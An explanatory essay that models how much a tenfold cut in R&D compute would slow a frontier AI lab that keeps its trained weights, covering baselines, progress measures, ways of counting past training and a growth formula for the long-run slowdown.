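# How much a sudden cut in training compute slows an AI lab that keeps its trained models

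## The question and the background it needs

An AI lab that loses most of its computing power ("compute") still has the models it trained before the loss. It can keep training them and use them for research. How much the loss slows the lab matters for AI governance because several proposals for slowing AI development work by limiting compute.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Roughly half went to serving customers. The other half, equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, was R&D compute, meaning all the computing power a lab uses to build better models, whether for experiments, AI research agents or final training runs. If a lab of that size lost nine tenths of its R&D compute overnight but kept its staff, code, data and best model, how fast would that model improve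 from then on?

The lab still has 87,000 H100-equivalents after the cut, somewhat fewer than the roughly 103,000 OpenAI used to run its entire business at the end of 2023. OpenAI then quadrupled its compute in each of the next two years. At that pace, a tenfold cut undoes about twenty months of hardware growth. The question is hard because the cut does not also set the lab's trained model back twenty months.

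### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, and a lab makes it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is hard to direct. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the rest of the process in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* as bringing out what this very large predictor can do.

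Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and the part that uses the most compute is usually reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as maths or programming problems. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

Leading companies rarely publish how much compute each stage uses. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured this for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Final training of the larger of its two reasoning models, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 1.22 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

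| Stage | What happens | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of about 6 trillion tokens (word fragments) | 1,050,000 | 86% |
| Mid-training and long-context training | More prediction, on selected data and long documents | 53,000 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitation of worked examples | 18,000 | 1.5% |
| Preference training | Adjustment towards the better of two answers | 700 | under 0.1% |
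| RL | Scored attempts at tasks | 96,000 | 8% |

Most of the compute in RL goes to generating the attempts. They averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took 87% of the energy that this model used in preference training and RL together. The chips that update the model were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts.

Other recipes give RL a much larger share than 8%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of very small models, found that the best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute to about 28% as the models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a coding model whose post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model.

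Final training is a small part of what a lab spends on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that it took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before a big run, and models that the companies never released. Morrison and colleagues counted chip time instead of money and found a similar split, with 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 going into development. The spending figures probably understate final training's share of computation, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does.

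OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. A tenfold cut would have left it with $500 million for all R&D compute, so it could have kept its final runs at full size only by giving up all its experiments and AI research agents.

### What the lab keeps, and what it costs to use

The lab keeps the weights of its best model, the option to train that model further with reinforcement learning (RL), and the ability to use it as a capable research assistant. The cut in compute affects all three to some degree.

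Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a lab can save them as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping the file takes no R&D compute, and training can resume from an exact copy months or years later. But running the model requires loading the weights into GPU memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding two terabytes takes about 25 of them.

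Companies routinely build on saved weights. Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling RL twentyfold on the pretrained model behind its predecessor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company's next two models both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from post-training alone. Even so, Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

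More RL is therefore a real option for the lab after the cut, but it takes compute. The final RL run of the large Olmo reasoning model would take about four days on 1,000 chips and about forty days on 100. Across the Olmo 3 family, Morrison and colleagues counted about eleven GPU-hours of RL trials and failed attempts for every GPU-hour in a final RL run. A lab left with a tenth of its compute can shorten the run, cut the trials or wait.

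The AI research assistant may be the most valuable thing the lab keeps. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A cut in compute limits how much of this help the lab can get, without reducing its quality. If the lab in the example used all its R&D compute to run the trillion-weight model, it could hold about 35,000 copies in memory before the cut and 3,500 after it, each handling many jobs at once. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored, The Rundown AI reported. The experiments that the assistant proposes need additional chips.

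### Effective compute, stocks and flows

Forecasters measure how much models have improved using effective compute, which is training compute weighted by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from each unit of training compute, relative to a reference year. It rises as labs use cleaner data, better model designs and better training methods, so training compute alone is not enough to measure improvement.

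Let 2025 be the reference year, with a software efficiency of 1. A lab that uses 100 units of computation to train a model in 2025 gets an effective compute of 100. Suppose a year of research raises software efficiency to 3. A new run of 100 units then has an effective compute of 300, so it produces a model as capable as a 2025 run of 300 units would have. The lab could also match its old model with a run of about 33 units.

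Suppose the lab's training budget is then cut to a tenth. A new run of 10 units, at an efficiency of 3, yields 30 units of effective compute, which is less than a third of the saved model's total, even after a year of better methods. A lab in this position has good reason to keep training from its saved weights and to delay starting from scratch for as long as it can.

The example also shows the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is an accumulated total, such as the 100 units of training already done. A flow is a rate, such as the units of training that a lab does per year. A compute cut reduces flows, so the lab trains less and runs fewer experiments each year, but it keeps the training it has finished. If methods didn't improve, a lab with a stock of 100 units that was adding 100 a year would reach 200 in one year. After a cut to 10 units a year, it would take ten years.

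A cut in compute reduces how much training the lab can do each year, and it also slows improvement in the lab's training methods. Software efficiency rises because people and AI agents think of improvements and test them in experiments, and most of those experiments need R&D compute. How much this improvement slows is a separate question, because the lab still has all its human researchers.

### Why the question arises in 2026

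Until recently a sudden tenfold cut was mostly a thought experiment. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week later the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *How to pace the US frontier*. One option in it would require labs to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on openly published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. For a lab that now spends half its compute on R&D, this is a tenfold cut, though the effective cut would be smaller because the group assumes some of the safety work would also advance capabilities. Labs have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models in September,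 according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), and Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Chips are scarce even for labs that want to go at full speed. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and Google cut the compute of a team under Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

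### Two simple answers

People new to the question tend to give one of two answers. Some expect a tenfold cut in compute to make progress ten times slower. They reason that every way of improving a model uses compute, since pretraining, RL, experiments and the AI assistants all run on the same chips. Their answer is a slowdown factor of 10, where the slowdown factor is the time needed to get from one capability level to another after the cut, divided by the time needed without it. The sum above gives the same result, ten years in place of one, but it assumes that methods stay fixed. If methods improve, the factor stays at 10 only if research also slows tenfold, and a lab that keeps all its people and a good AI assistant may well do better than that.

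Others say the cut hardly matters, with a slowdown factor close to 1, because the lab has already done the expensive part and can keep improving the model it has. OpenAI's 18 months on one base model are weak support for this view, because its compute was growing throughout. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Cursor also made gains on an unchanged base, but it used twenty times as much RL to do so. Both companies avoided a new pretraining run but spent heavily on further development, so neither case shows how much progress a lab can make with old weights when it has to spend less.

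Published modelling gives a slowdown of roughly sixfold, which is between these answers, but the figure depends a good deal on how one counts the training already done.

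## Specifying the cut, the baseline and the measure of progress

A sixfold slowdown can mean a delay of ten months or two and a half years. The delay depends on which compute the lab loses and for how long, how fast its compute would otherwise have grown, and how progress is measured.

### Which compute the lab loses

Labs divide their chips between customers and R&D in very different proportions.

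| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

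The most recent figures come from Anthropic's securities filing for its planned share sale, which gives a total compute bill of $8.95 billion for the half-year, including $2.4 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, and counted the rest as training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The OpenAI row is older and less certain. Epoch AI built it from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The row also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Anthropic's 2025 row comes from press reports of the company's own projections, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative.

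None of these companies reports what share of its R&D compute goes to final training runs. The best available estimates, by Denain and Wu, range from about 10% at OpenAI to 23% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the final-run spending behind it went on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Research agents are now numerous enough that an estimate should count their compute separately. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that Anthropic had more than 30,000 of them at work at any one time in August 2026. If they ran on the trillion-weight model described earlier, they would occupy about 7,500 H100s if each copy of the model served a hundred agents, or 75,000 if each copy served ten, which is most of what the example lab has left after its cut.

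People use "a tenfold cut in training compute" to describe two different events. Suppose a lab has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 10 for final runs and 90 for experiments and agents. A tenfold cut to final runs alone removes 9 units. If the lab can reallocate its chips, it can restore the final runs by giving up a tenth of its other work, and it will hardly slow down. A tenfold cut to all R&D compute removes 90 units. A legal cap on the size of a final run is milder than either cut, because the lab keeps the 9 units and can use them for experiments. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 shows that a smaller final run doesn't necessarily mean a lab has less compute.

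If the cut falls on all of the lab's chips, the size of the cut to R&D depends on how many customers the lab keeps serving. The example lab has 174,000 H100-equivalents left after losing nine tenths of its chips. Keeping the half-and-half split between R&D and customers leaves 87,000 for R&D, a tenfold cut. Dropping every customer leaves all 174,000 for R&D, which is only a fivefold cut but ends the lab's revenue. Keeping as many customers as possible leaves nothing for R&D. At Anthropic, losing about two thirds of all chips would end R&D if the company kept serving every customer.

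### Size, notice and freedom to move chips

Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a lab that loses chips can probably choose which workloads to cut. A regulator could remove that choice, for instance by reserving shares of compute for customers and safety work.

The size of a cut also depends on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost far more than capacity on long contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. If a lab in that position had to halve its spending, it would give up the most expensive chips first if it could, and so lose less than half its computation. The same number of chips can also do different amounts of computation, depending on how much of their capacity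 sits idle. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining gets 15% to 35% of the arithmetic a chip could do at full speed, and that RL gets 5% to 20%, so moving a chip from pretraining to RL would usually reduce the computation it does.

A lab is more likely to lose chips with some warning than overnight, though most thought experiments assume an overnight loss. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under contracts worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. For comparison, its whole compute bill in the third quarter came to about $3.3 billion a month. Tom's Hardware notes that either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Most of Anthropic's other large contracts run for years and are hard to leave.

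Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's final training run lasted between 90 and 165 days, so a lab with 90 days' notice of a cut could finish a similar run that was already half done. It would then enter the shortage with a better model than a lab that lost its chips without notice.

### The baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the cut. Labs' compute is growing, though the simplest baseline freezes it at its current level, as in the earlier comparison between a lab that adds 100 units of training a year and one that adds 10. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget.

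Suppose a lab trains at a rate of 100 units a year and wants to add 400 units to its stock, with no improvement in methods. If the rate stays constant, this takes four years. If the rate triples every year, the lab has added 100 × (3^t − 1) / ln 3 units after t years, and it reaches 400 in about a year and a half. The table compares three shocks with each of these baselines.

| Shock to compute | Years to add 400 units | Slowdown factor against frozen compute (4 years) | Slowdown factor against compute that triples yearly (1.5 years) |
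|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops, with no drop | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Tenfold drop, then flat | 40 | 10 | 26 |
| Tenfold drop, then tripling every year | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

A lasting tenfold drop in compute gives a factor of 10 against a baseline of frozen compute and 26 against a baseline of growing compute. Better methods would lower both numbers, but the cut would still look larger against the growing baseline.

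This lab loses more time when its growth stops than when it loses nine tenths of its chips and then resumes growing. After the chip loss, it ends up about two years behind where it would have been and falls no further behind, because two years of tripling make up for a tenfold loss. When growth stops, the gap widens every year. The order reverses for a nearer target, so an estimate needs to specify a target as well as a baseline. Adding only 100 units takes about 1.5 times as long when growth stops, and 3.4 times as long after the drop and recovery.

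Postponing a training run is different from cutting a lab's compute. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, it kept all its chips and could use them for other work in the meantime. If the run then goes ahead as planned, a six-week postponement delays the model by about six weeks, or less if the lab uses the wait to improve its methods. A slowdown factor is a confusing way to express this delay because it depends on how far away the target was. The same six weeks gives a factor of 1.08 for a target that was a year and a half away and 1.5 for one that was twelve weeks away.

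A growing baseline also requires an assumption about how long the growth will last, and fourfold annual growth is reasonable for one year but doubtful for five. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each further tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because the lab needs new data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. These longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from around 2030, on the trend at the time, to about 2035. World supply also limits growth. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-supplied AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, and its chip sales data show total capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. If those five had 40% of the total and quadrupled their holdings every year, they would own all of it in about two years.

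Methods improve in the baseline too, and lately they have improved faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of it to help from AI. A forecaster who extends Anthropic's trend from before October 2025 would therefore assume a baseline in which models improve about half as fast as they do now.

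### Choosing a measure

Effective compute is the easiest measure to calculate with, because a loss of chips reduces it directly, but nobody can observe it. Labs often keep their training compute secret, and researchers have to infer software efficiency from how well models perform. Epoch AI does this by combining a trend in capability with data on training compute, then statistically dividing the gains between more compute and better software. An estimate expressed in effective compute therefore still depends on some test of what models can do.

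One such test is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training had improved by 6 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, roughly half a year ahead of the 14-point trend. Epoch AI had changed the index's statistical method a week earlier, so the new score and the old trend may not be exactly comparable.

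A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR measures task length by timing people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

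Neither measure can detect a small delay. The index rises 14 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to 1.6 points. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs from 159 to 166, which is more than five months of progress. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks in the time-horizon set, its estimate depends on the few longest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR has since added harder tasks.

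The choice of measure can also make one response to the cut look better than another. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works well. A lab that responds to a cut by putting its remaining chips into RL on coding may look only mildly slowed on time horizon but much more slowed on a broader test, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Measuring ordinary work may give a third result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends overstate the tasks that AI can handle in practice. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

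The slowdown factor compares two times, so it does not depend on the units used to measure progress, but a ratio of gains does. If a lab's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours and a cut slows progress sixfold, the horizon would reach about 40 hours in a year, instead of about 270 without the cut. The lab would gain one sixth as many doublings but only one nineteenth as many hours, so an analyst who counted hours would mistakenly report a nineteenfold slowdown.

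It also helps to say which model counts as the lab's best. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and was using them only internally. Public scores can therefore lag behind a lab's best model by months, and a lab could hide the first months of a slowdown by releasing models it already had.

### Turning a slowdown factor into a delay

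Suppose a cut slows a lab's progress sixfold and the target is a model 7 index points above its current best. Without the cut, the lab would gain 14 points a year and reach the target in 6 months. With the cut it needs 36 months, a delay of 30 months. If a cut lasts until the lab reaches the target, the delay is (F − 1) × T, where F is the slowdown factor and T is the time the lab would have needed without the cut.

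Suppose the cut ends after a year. In those 12 months the lab makes two months' worth of normal progress. It then needs another four months at full speed, so it reaches the target after 16 months instead of 6, a delay of 10 months. For a cut that ends before the lab reaches the target, the delay is L × (1 − 1/F), where L is the length of the cut. This assumes that the lab's compute and methods return at once to where they would have been without the cut. If compute returns only to its level before the cut, the lab will keep falling further behind the baseline, where compute continues to grow.

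If progress slows by a factor of 10 instead of 6, the one-year cut delays the lab by 10.8 months instead of 10, but the lasting cut delays it by 54 months instead of 30. Forecasters who disagree sharply about the factor can therefore agree about the effect of a short cut. The delay also depends on how fast the lab would have improved without the cut. If it would have improved twice as fast, the target would have been 3 months away instead of 6, and a lasting sixfold slowdown would delay reaching it by 15 months instead of 30.

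The same conversion works for time horizon. At the normal doubling time of 3.6 months, six months of progress would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 86. A sixfold slowdown stretches the doubling time to almost 22 months, so the lab again needs 36 months to reach the same horizon.

### A checklist for published estimates

Anyone who publishes an estimate should state:

- Which compute the lab loses, in chips, money or computation. Otherwise readers may mistake a cut to final runs, worth perhaps a tenth of R&D compute, for the loss of nearly all of it.
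- Whether the lab can move its remaining chips. A tenfold loss of all chips can be a fivefold cut to R&D or the end of it.
- How much notice the lab gets and how long the cut lasts. A reader who assumes that a one-year cut is permanent will turn a 10-month delay into a 30-month one.
- How compute and methods would have developed without the cut. Two analysts with different baselines can report factors of 10 and 26 for the same event.
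- The measure, the starting model and the target. Without them, a reader can't tell a ratio of times from a ratio of gains, or convert the factor into months.

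## Deciding how to count the training already done

Even when analysts agree on the cut, the baseline and the measure, their answers can differ widely depending on how they count the lab's past training. If a lab loses nine tenths of its R&D compute and keeps its best model, the model's effective compute grows over the next three years by a factor of 1.6 under one count, 16 under another and 4.7 under a third. The third count comes closest to what the lab physically does.

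### One example, three counts

Suppose the lab's software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year and its hardware stays fixed. After the cut, the lab does less research, and software efficiency rises only 2.5-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which can be added from year to year, software improves by 1 order a year before the cut and about 0.4 orders a year after it. Without the cut, the lab would gain 3 orders, or a thousandfold, in three years.

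The crudest method treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and divides the stock of training compute by ten. This removes 1 order of magnitude on the first day. Better software then adds 0.4 orders a year, or 1.2 over three years, which leaves a net gain of 0.2 orders.

A cut in training compute doesn't change the weights of the models a lab has already trained. Cutting the stock, however, implies that the lab's best model loses nine tenths of its effective compute overnight and that the lab needs two and a half years to recover it. That calculation would be right for a lab that had to train a new model from scratch on its smaller budget, perhaps because it had lost its weights, but it overstates the slowdown for a lab that can build on its old model.

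Another analyst might keep the stock of past training and multiply all of it by the latest software efficiency. The total then doesn't fall on the day of the cut, and better software raises it by 1.2 orders of magnitude over three years. The example leaves out new training because it adds little. If the stock equals two years of training at the old rate, three years at a tenth of that rate add only 15% to it.

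Multiplying the stock applies each new method to training that the lab finished before the method existed. The lab that trained a model with 100 units at an efficiency of 1 and then tripled its software efficiency would count the saved model as 300 units, although nobody has trained it any further. The error is clearest for a lab that loses all its training chips but keeps enough others for research, because its best model would appear to keep improving as fast as its methods did. A few kinds of progress, such as better instructions or tools, do improve an old model with almost no extra compute, but the lab has to do some training to benefit from a better pretraining method. Multiplying the stock therefore understates the slowdown.

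The third method lets new methods raise only the value of new training. Let E be the effective compute of the lab's best model, T the training compute that the lab uses per year, and S its software efficiency. Then

E' = T·S

where E' is the amount by which E grows per year. Past training stays in the total at the value it had when the lab did it. The calculation for the example goes as follows.

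1. Set E to 1 on the day of the cut. Growth of 1 order a year is a continuous rate of ln 10, or about 2.3 a year, so T·S was 2.3 just before the cut.
2. The cut divides T by ten, so T·S falls to 0.23.
3. Software efficiency then rises by 0.4 orders a year, so after t years T·S is 0.23 × 10^(0.4t).
4. Adding up this flow over t years gives E = 1 + 0.25 × (10^(0.4t) − 1). The 0.25 is the flow just after the cut divided by the rate at which it grows, 0.23 / (0.4 × 2.3).
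5. After three years 10^(0.4t) is 15.8, so E is 1 + 0.25 × 14.8 = 4.7, a gain of 0.67 orders.

| Count | Orders gained in three years | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cut the stock | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Add up new training (E' = T·S) | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Multiply the stock | 1.2 | 16 |

The example assumes that hardware was flat before the cut. If it had been growing fourfold a year instead, the lab would have been adding to its stock faster when the cut came. Over the next three years, a lab that froze its hardware at that point would gain 3.2 orders of magnitude, and a lab whose hardware was cut would gain 0.84, still only about a quarter of the progress.

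### Why progress falls tenfold and then partly recovers

Under E' = T·S, the lab's speed changes a good deal in the years after the cut.

| Years after the cut | Rate of progress (orders a year) | Total gained (orders) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 3.40 |

The rate of progress here is the relative growth rate of E, which is T·S/E. On the day of the cut, T drops tenfold while S and E stay the same, so the rate also drops tenfold, from 1 order of magnitude a year to 0.1. Software efficiency (S) then starts to rise by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, while E rises by only 0.1. Each month's training therefore adds a larger fraction to E, and the rate of progress climbs.

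Let g = T·S/E be the rate of progress. The relative growth rate of g is the growth rate of T plus the growth rate of S, minus g. With hardware frozen, T doesn't grow, so g rises while it is below the growth rate of software and levels off at that rate, which is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in the example.

After ten years the lab has gained 3.4 orders of magnitude, whereas multiplying the stock would give 4.0. The lab never closes this gap of 0.6 orders, which equals a year and a half of progress at the new rate. Multiplying the stock therefore gives the right eventual speed in this example but leaves out the slow years before the lab reaches it. Those years matter most to anyone who expects the cut to be short or the target to be near.

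The total includes models that the lab retired long ago, even though a lab that trains a new model from scratch can't carry over the computation that went into the old one. This matters little for a fast-growing lab. If E has been growing tenfold a year, 90% of it comes from the past year's training and 99% from the past two years. The old training's share of the total also falls quickly after the cut. Three years on, training done since the cut makes up 79% of the total, even though the lab would have done the same amount of computation in under four months at its old rate.

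### Why forecasting models multiply

Multiplication makes sense in the setting where forecasters adopted it. Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as software times physical compute, and applies this to the largest training run of the day. A lab that starts a run from scratch uses its latest methods throughout, so it should multiply all of the run's compute by its latest software efficiency. Davidson wanted to know how soon growing budgets and better methods would take AI from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. Chips kept getting more plentiful in that scenario, so it didn't matter how the formula would treat a lab that suddenly had fewer.

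Later models kept the formula. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, notes that Davidson's model converts research into software efficiency and then multiplies that by training compute. It says the same of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation could affect the economy.

While hardware and software both grow at steady rates, multiplying the stock of training compute by current software efficiency gives the same forecast as adding up new training at the efficiency of its time (E' = T·S). If hardware grows fourfold a year and software efficiency tenfold, the sum is always about 0.38 times the product, so both grow at the same rate and a forecaster can set the units so that they match. A sudden cut changes that ratio. A model that has extended past trends well can therefore still predict the effects of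 a cut poorly, and an analyst who borrows one should check how it counts past training.

### Letting research get harder

The example took 0.4 orders a year as given. In practice the speed of software progress depends on how much research the lab does and on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. Forecasters usually describe this with a law from the economics of growth:

S'/S = R / S^b

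S'/S is the relative growth rate of software efficiency. R is research effort, the combined input of experiments, people and AI agents. The difficulty exponent, b, sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 1, a lab that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If b is 2, it needs four times the effort, and if b is 0, it needs no extra effort. The economist Charles Jones proposed a law of this kind in 1995 to explain why economic growth had not accelerated even though the number of researchers had risen greatly.

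This law and E' = T·S determine how much the cut slows the lab in the long run. Let F now be the factor by which the cut reduces training, k the factor by which it reduces research effort, and N the slowdown factor. We compare a lab whose compute was cut with one whose compute wasn't at the points where their best models are equally capable, rather than on the same date. Their AI research assistants are then equally good, so any difference in research effort comes from the cut.

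The cut lab reaches a given level of capability after more years of research than the uncut lab, so its software is more efficient at that level, by a factor of s. Once the early disruption has passed, s and N settle at constant values, and N can be calculated in three steps.

1. The cut lab does 1/F as much training per year, at s times the efficiency. Its effective compute therefore grows s/F times as fast as the uncut lab's at the same level. By definition this ratio is 1/N, so N = F/s.
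2. The cut lab has 1/k of the research effort and faces a difficulty s^b times as great, so its software efficiency grows k·s^b times more slowly. Since s is constant, both labs make the same software gains between one level of capability and the next, and the cut lab takes N times as long over them. So N = k·s^b.
3. The first result gives s = F/N. Putting this into the second gives N = k·(F/N)^b, and solving for N gives

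N = F^(b/(1+b)) · k^(1/(1+b))

With F = 10, k = 2.5 and b = 1, N is the square root of 10 × 2.5, which is 5. The software ratio s is then 10/5 = 2, so the cut lab has twice the software efficiency of the uncut lab when their models are equally good. The cut lab does a tenth of the training at twice the efficiency, so it adds effective compute at a fifth of the speed. Its research effort is 2.5 times lower and software progress is twice as difficult, so its software also improves at a fifth of the speed, consistent with N = 5.

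### What the formula implies

When b is near 0, the formula reduces to N = k. Improvements never get harder to find, so the cut lab can make up for its reduced training with ever better software, and in the long run only the slowdown in research matters. When b is very large, N approaches F. Further research yields almost nothing, so both labs improve by training alone, and a tenfold cut in training makes progress ten times slower. The table gives N for a tenfold cut at values of b between these extremes.

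| Difficulty exponent b | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Very large | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The slowdown factor can be near 1, as people who think the cut hardly matters believe, only if research continues almost undisturbed and improvements never get harder. Suppose a lab's people and AI assistants were so good that the cut didn't slow its research at all (k = 1). With b = 1, the lab would still improve 3.2 times more slowly, because it would have only a tenth of the training compute to put its discoveries into a model.

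The formula gives the long-run slowdown, but the slowdown is larger just after the cut. At that point the two labs have the same software, so s is 1 and the slowdown is the full tenfold. It falls towards N only as the cut lab's software becomes better than what an uncut lab would have at the same capability. The next table shows the average slowdown from the day of the cut until the lab reaches a given target. Both columns use F = 10 and k = 2.5, start with software and effective compute growing at 1 order a year, and hold each lab's research effort constant.

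| Target for effective compute | Slowdown factor if b = 0 | Slowdown factor if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the starting level | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 times | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Long run (the formula) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The b = 0 column is the earlier example, in which software improved at a steady rate regardless of past progress. That lab eventually slows only 2.5-fold, but it takes almost six times as long to double its effective compute as it would without the cut. For near targets, b matters less than in the long run, and the size of the cut matters more.

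The formula also covers other sizes of cut if we know how research effort responds to compute. Suppose the elasticity is a constant 0.4, so 1% less compute reduces research effort by about 0.4%. A tenfold cut then gives k = 10^0.4, or 2.5. With b = 1, N is roughly F^0.7, so halving R&D compute would slow the lab by a factor of 1.6, and a hundredfold cut by a factor of 25.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that a lab may use for capabilities R&D, with the rest going to customers, safety research and similar uses. That share is 64% in the paper's example of a lab's disclosure to auditors. Reducing it to 15%, a cap the paper discusses, would be a 4.3-fold cut, and the formula gives a slowdown of 2.8 for a cut of that size. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion,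 a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by a year. A lasting slowdown of 2.8 would cause that delay if the lab would otherwise have needed about seven months to reach it. The comparison is loose, because under a cap on share the lab's R&D compute can grow with its total compute, while the formula assumes frozen hardware.

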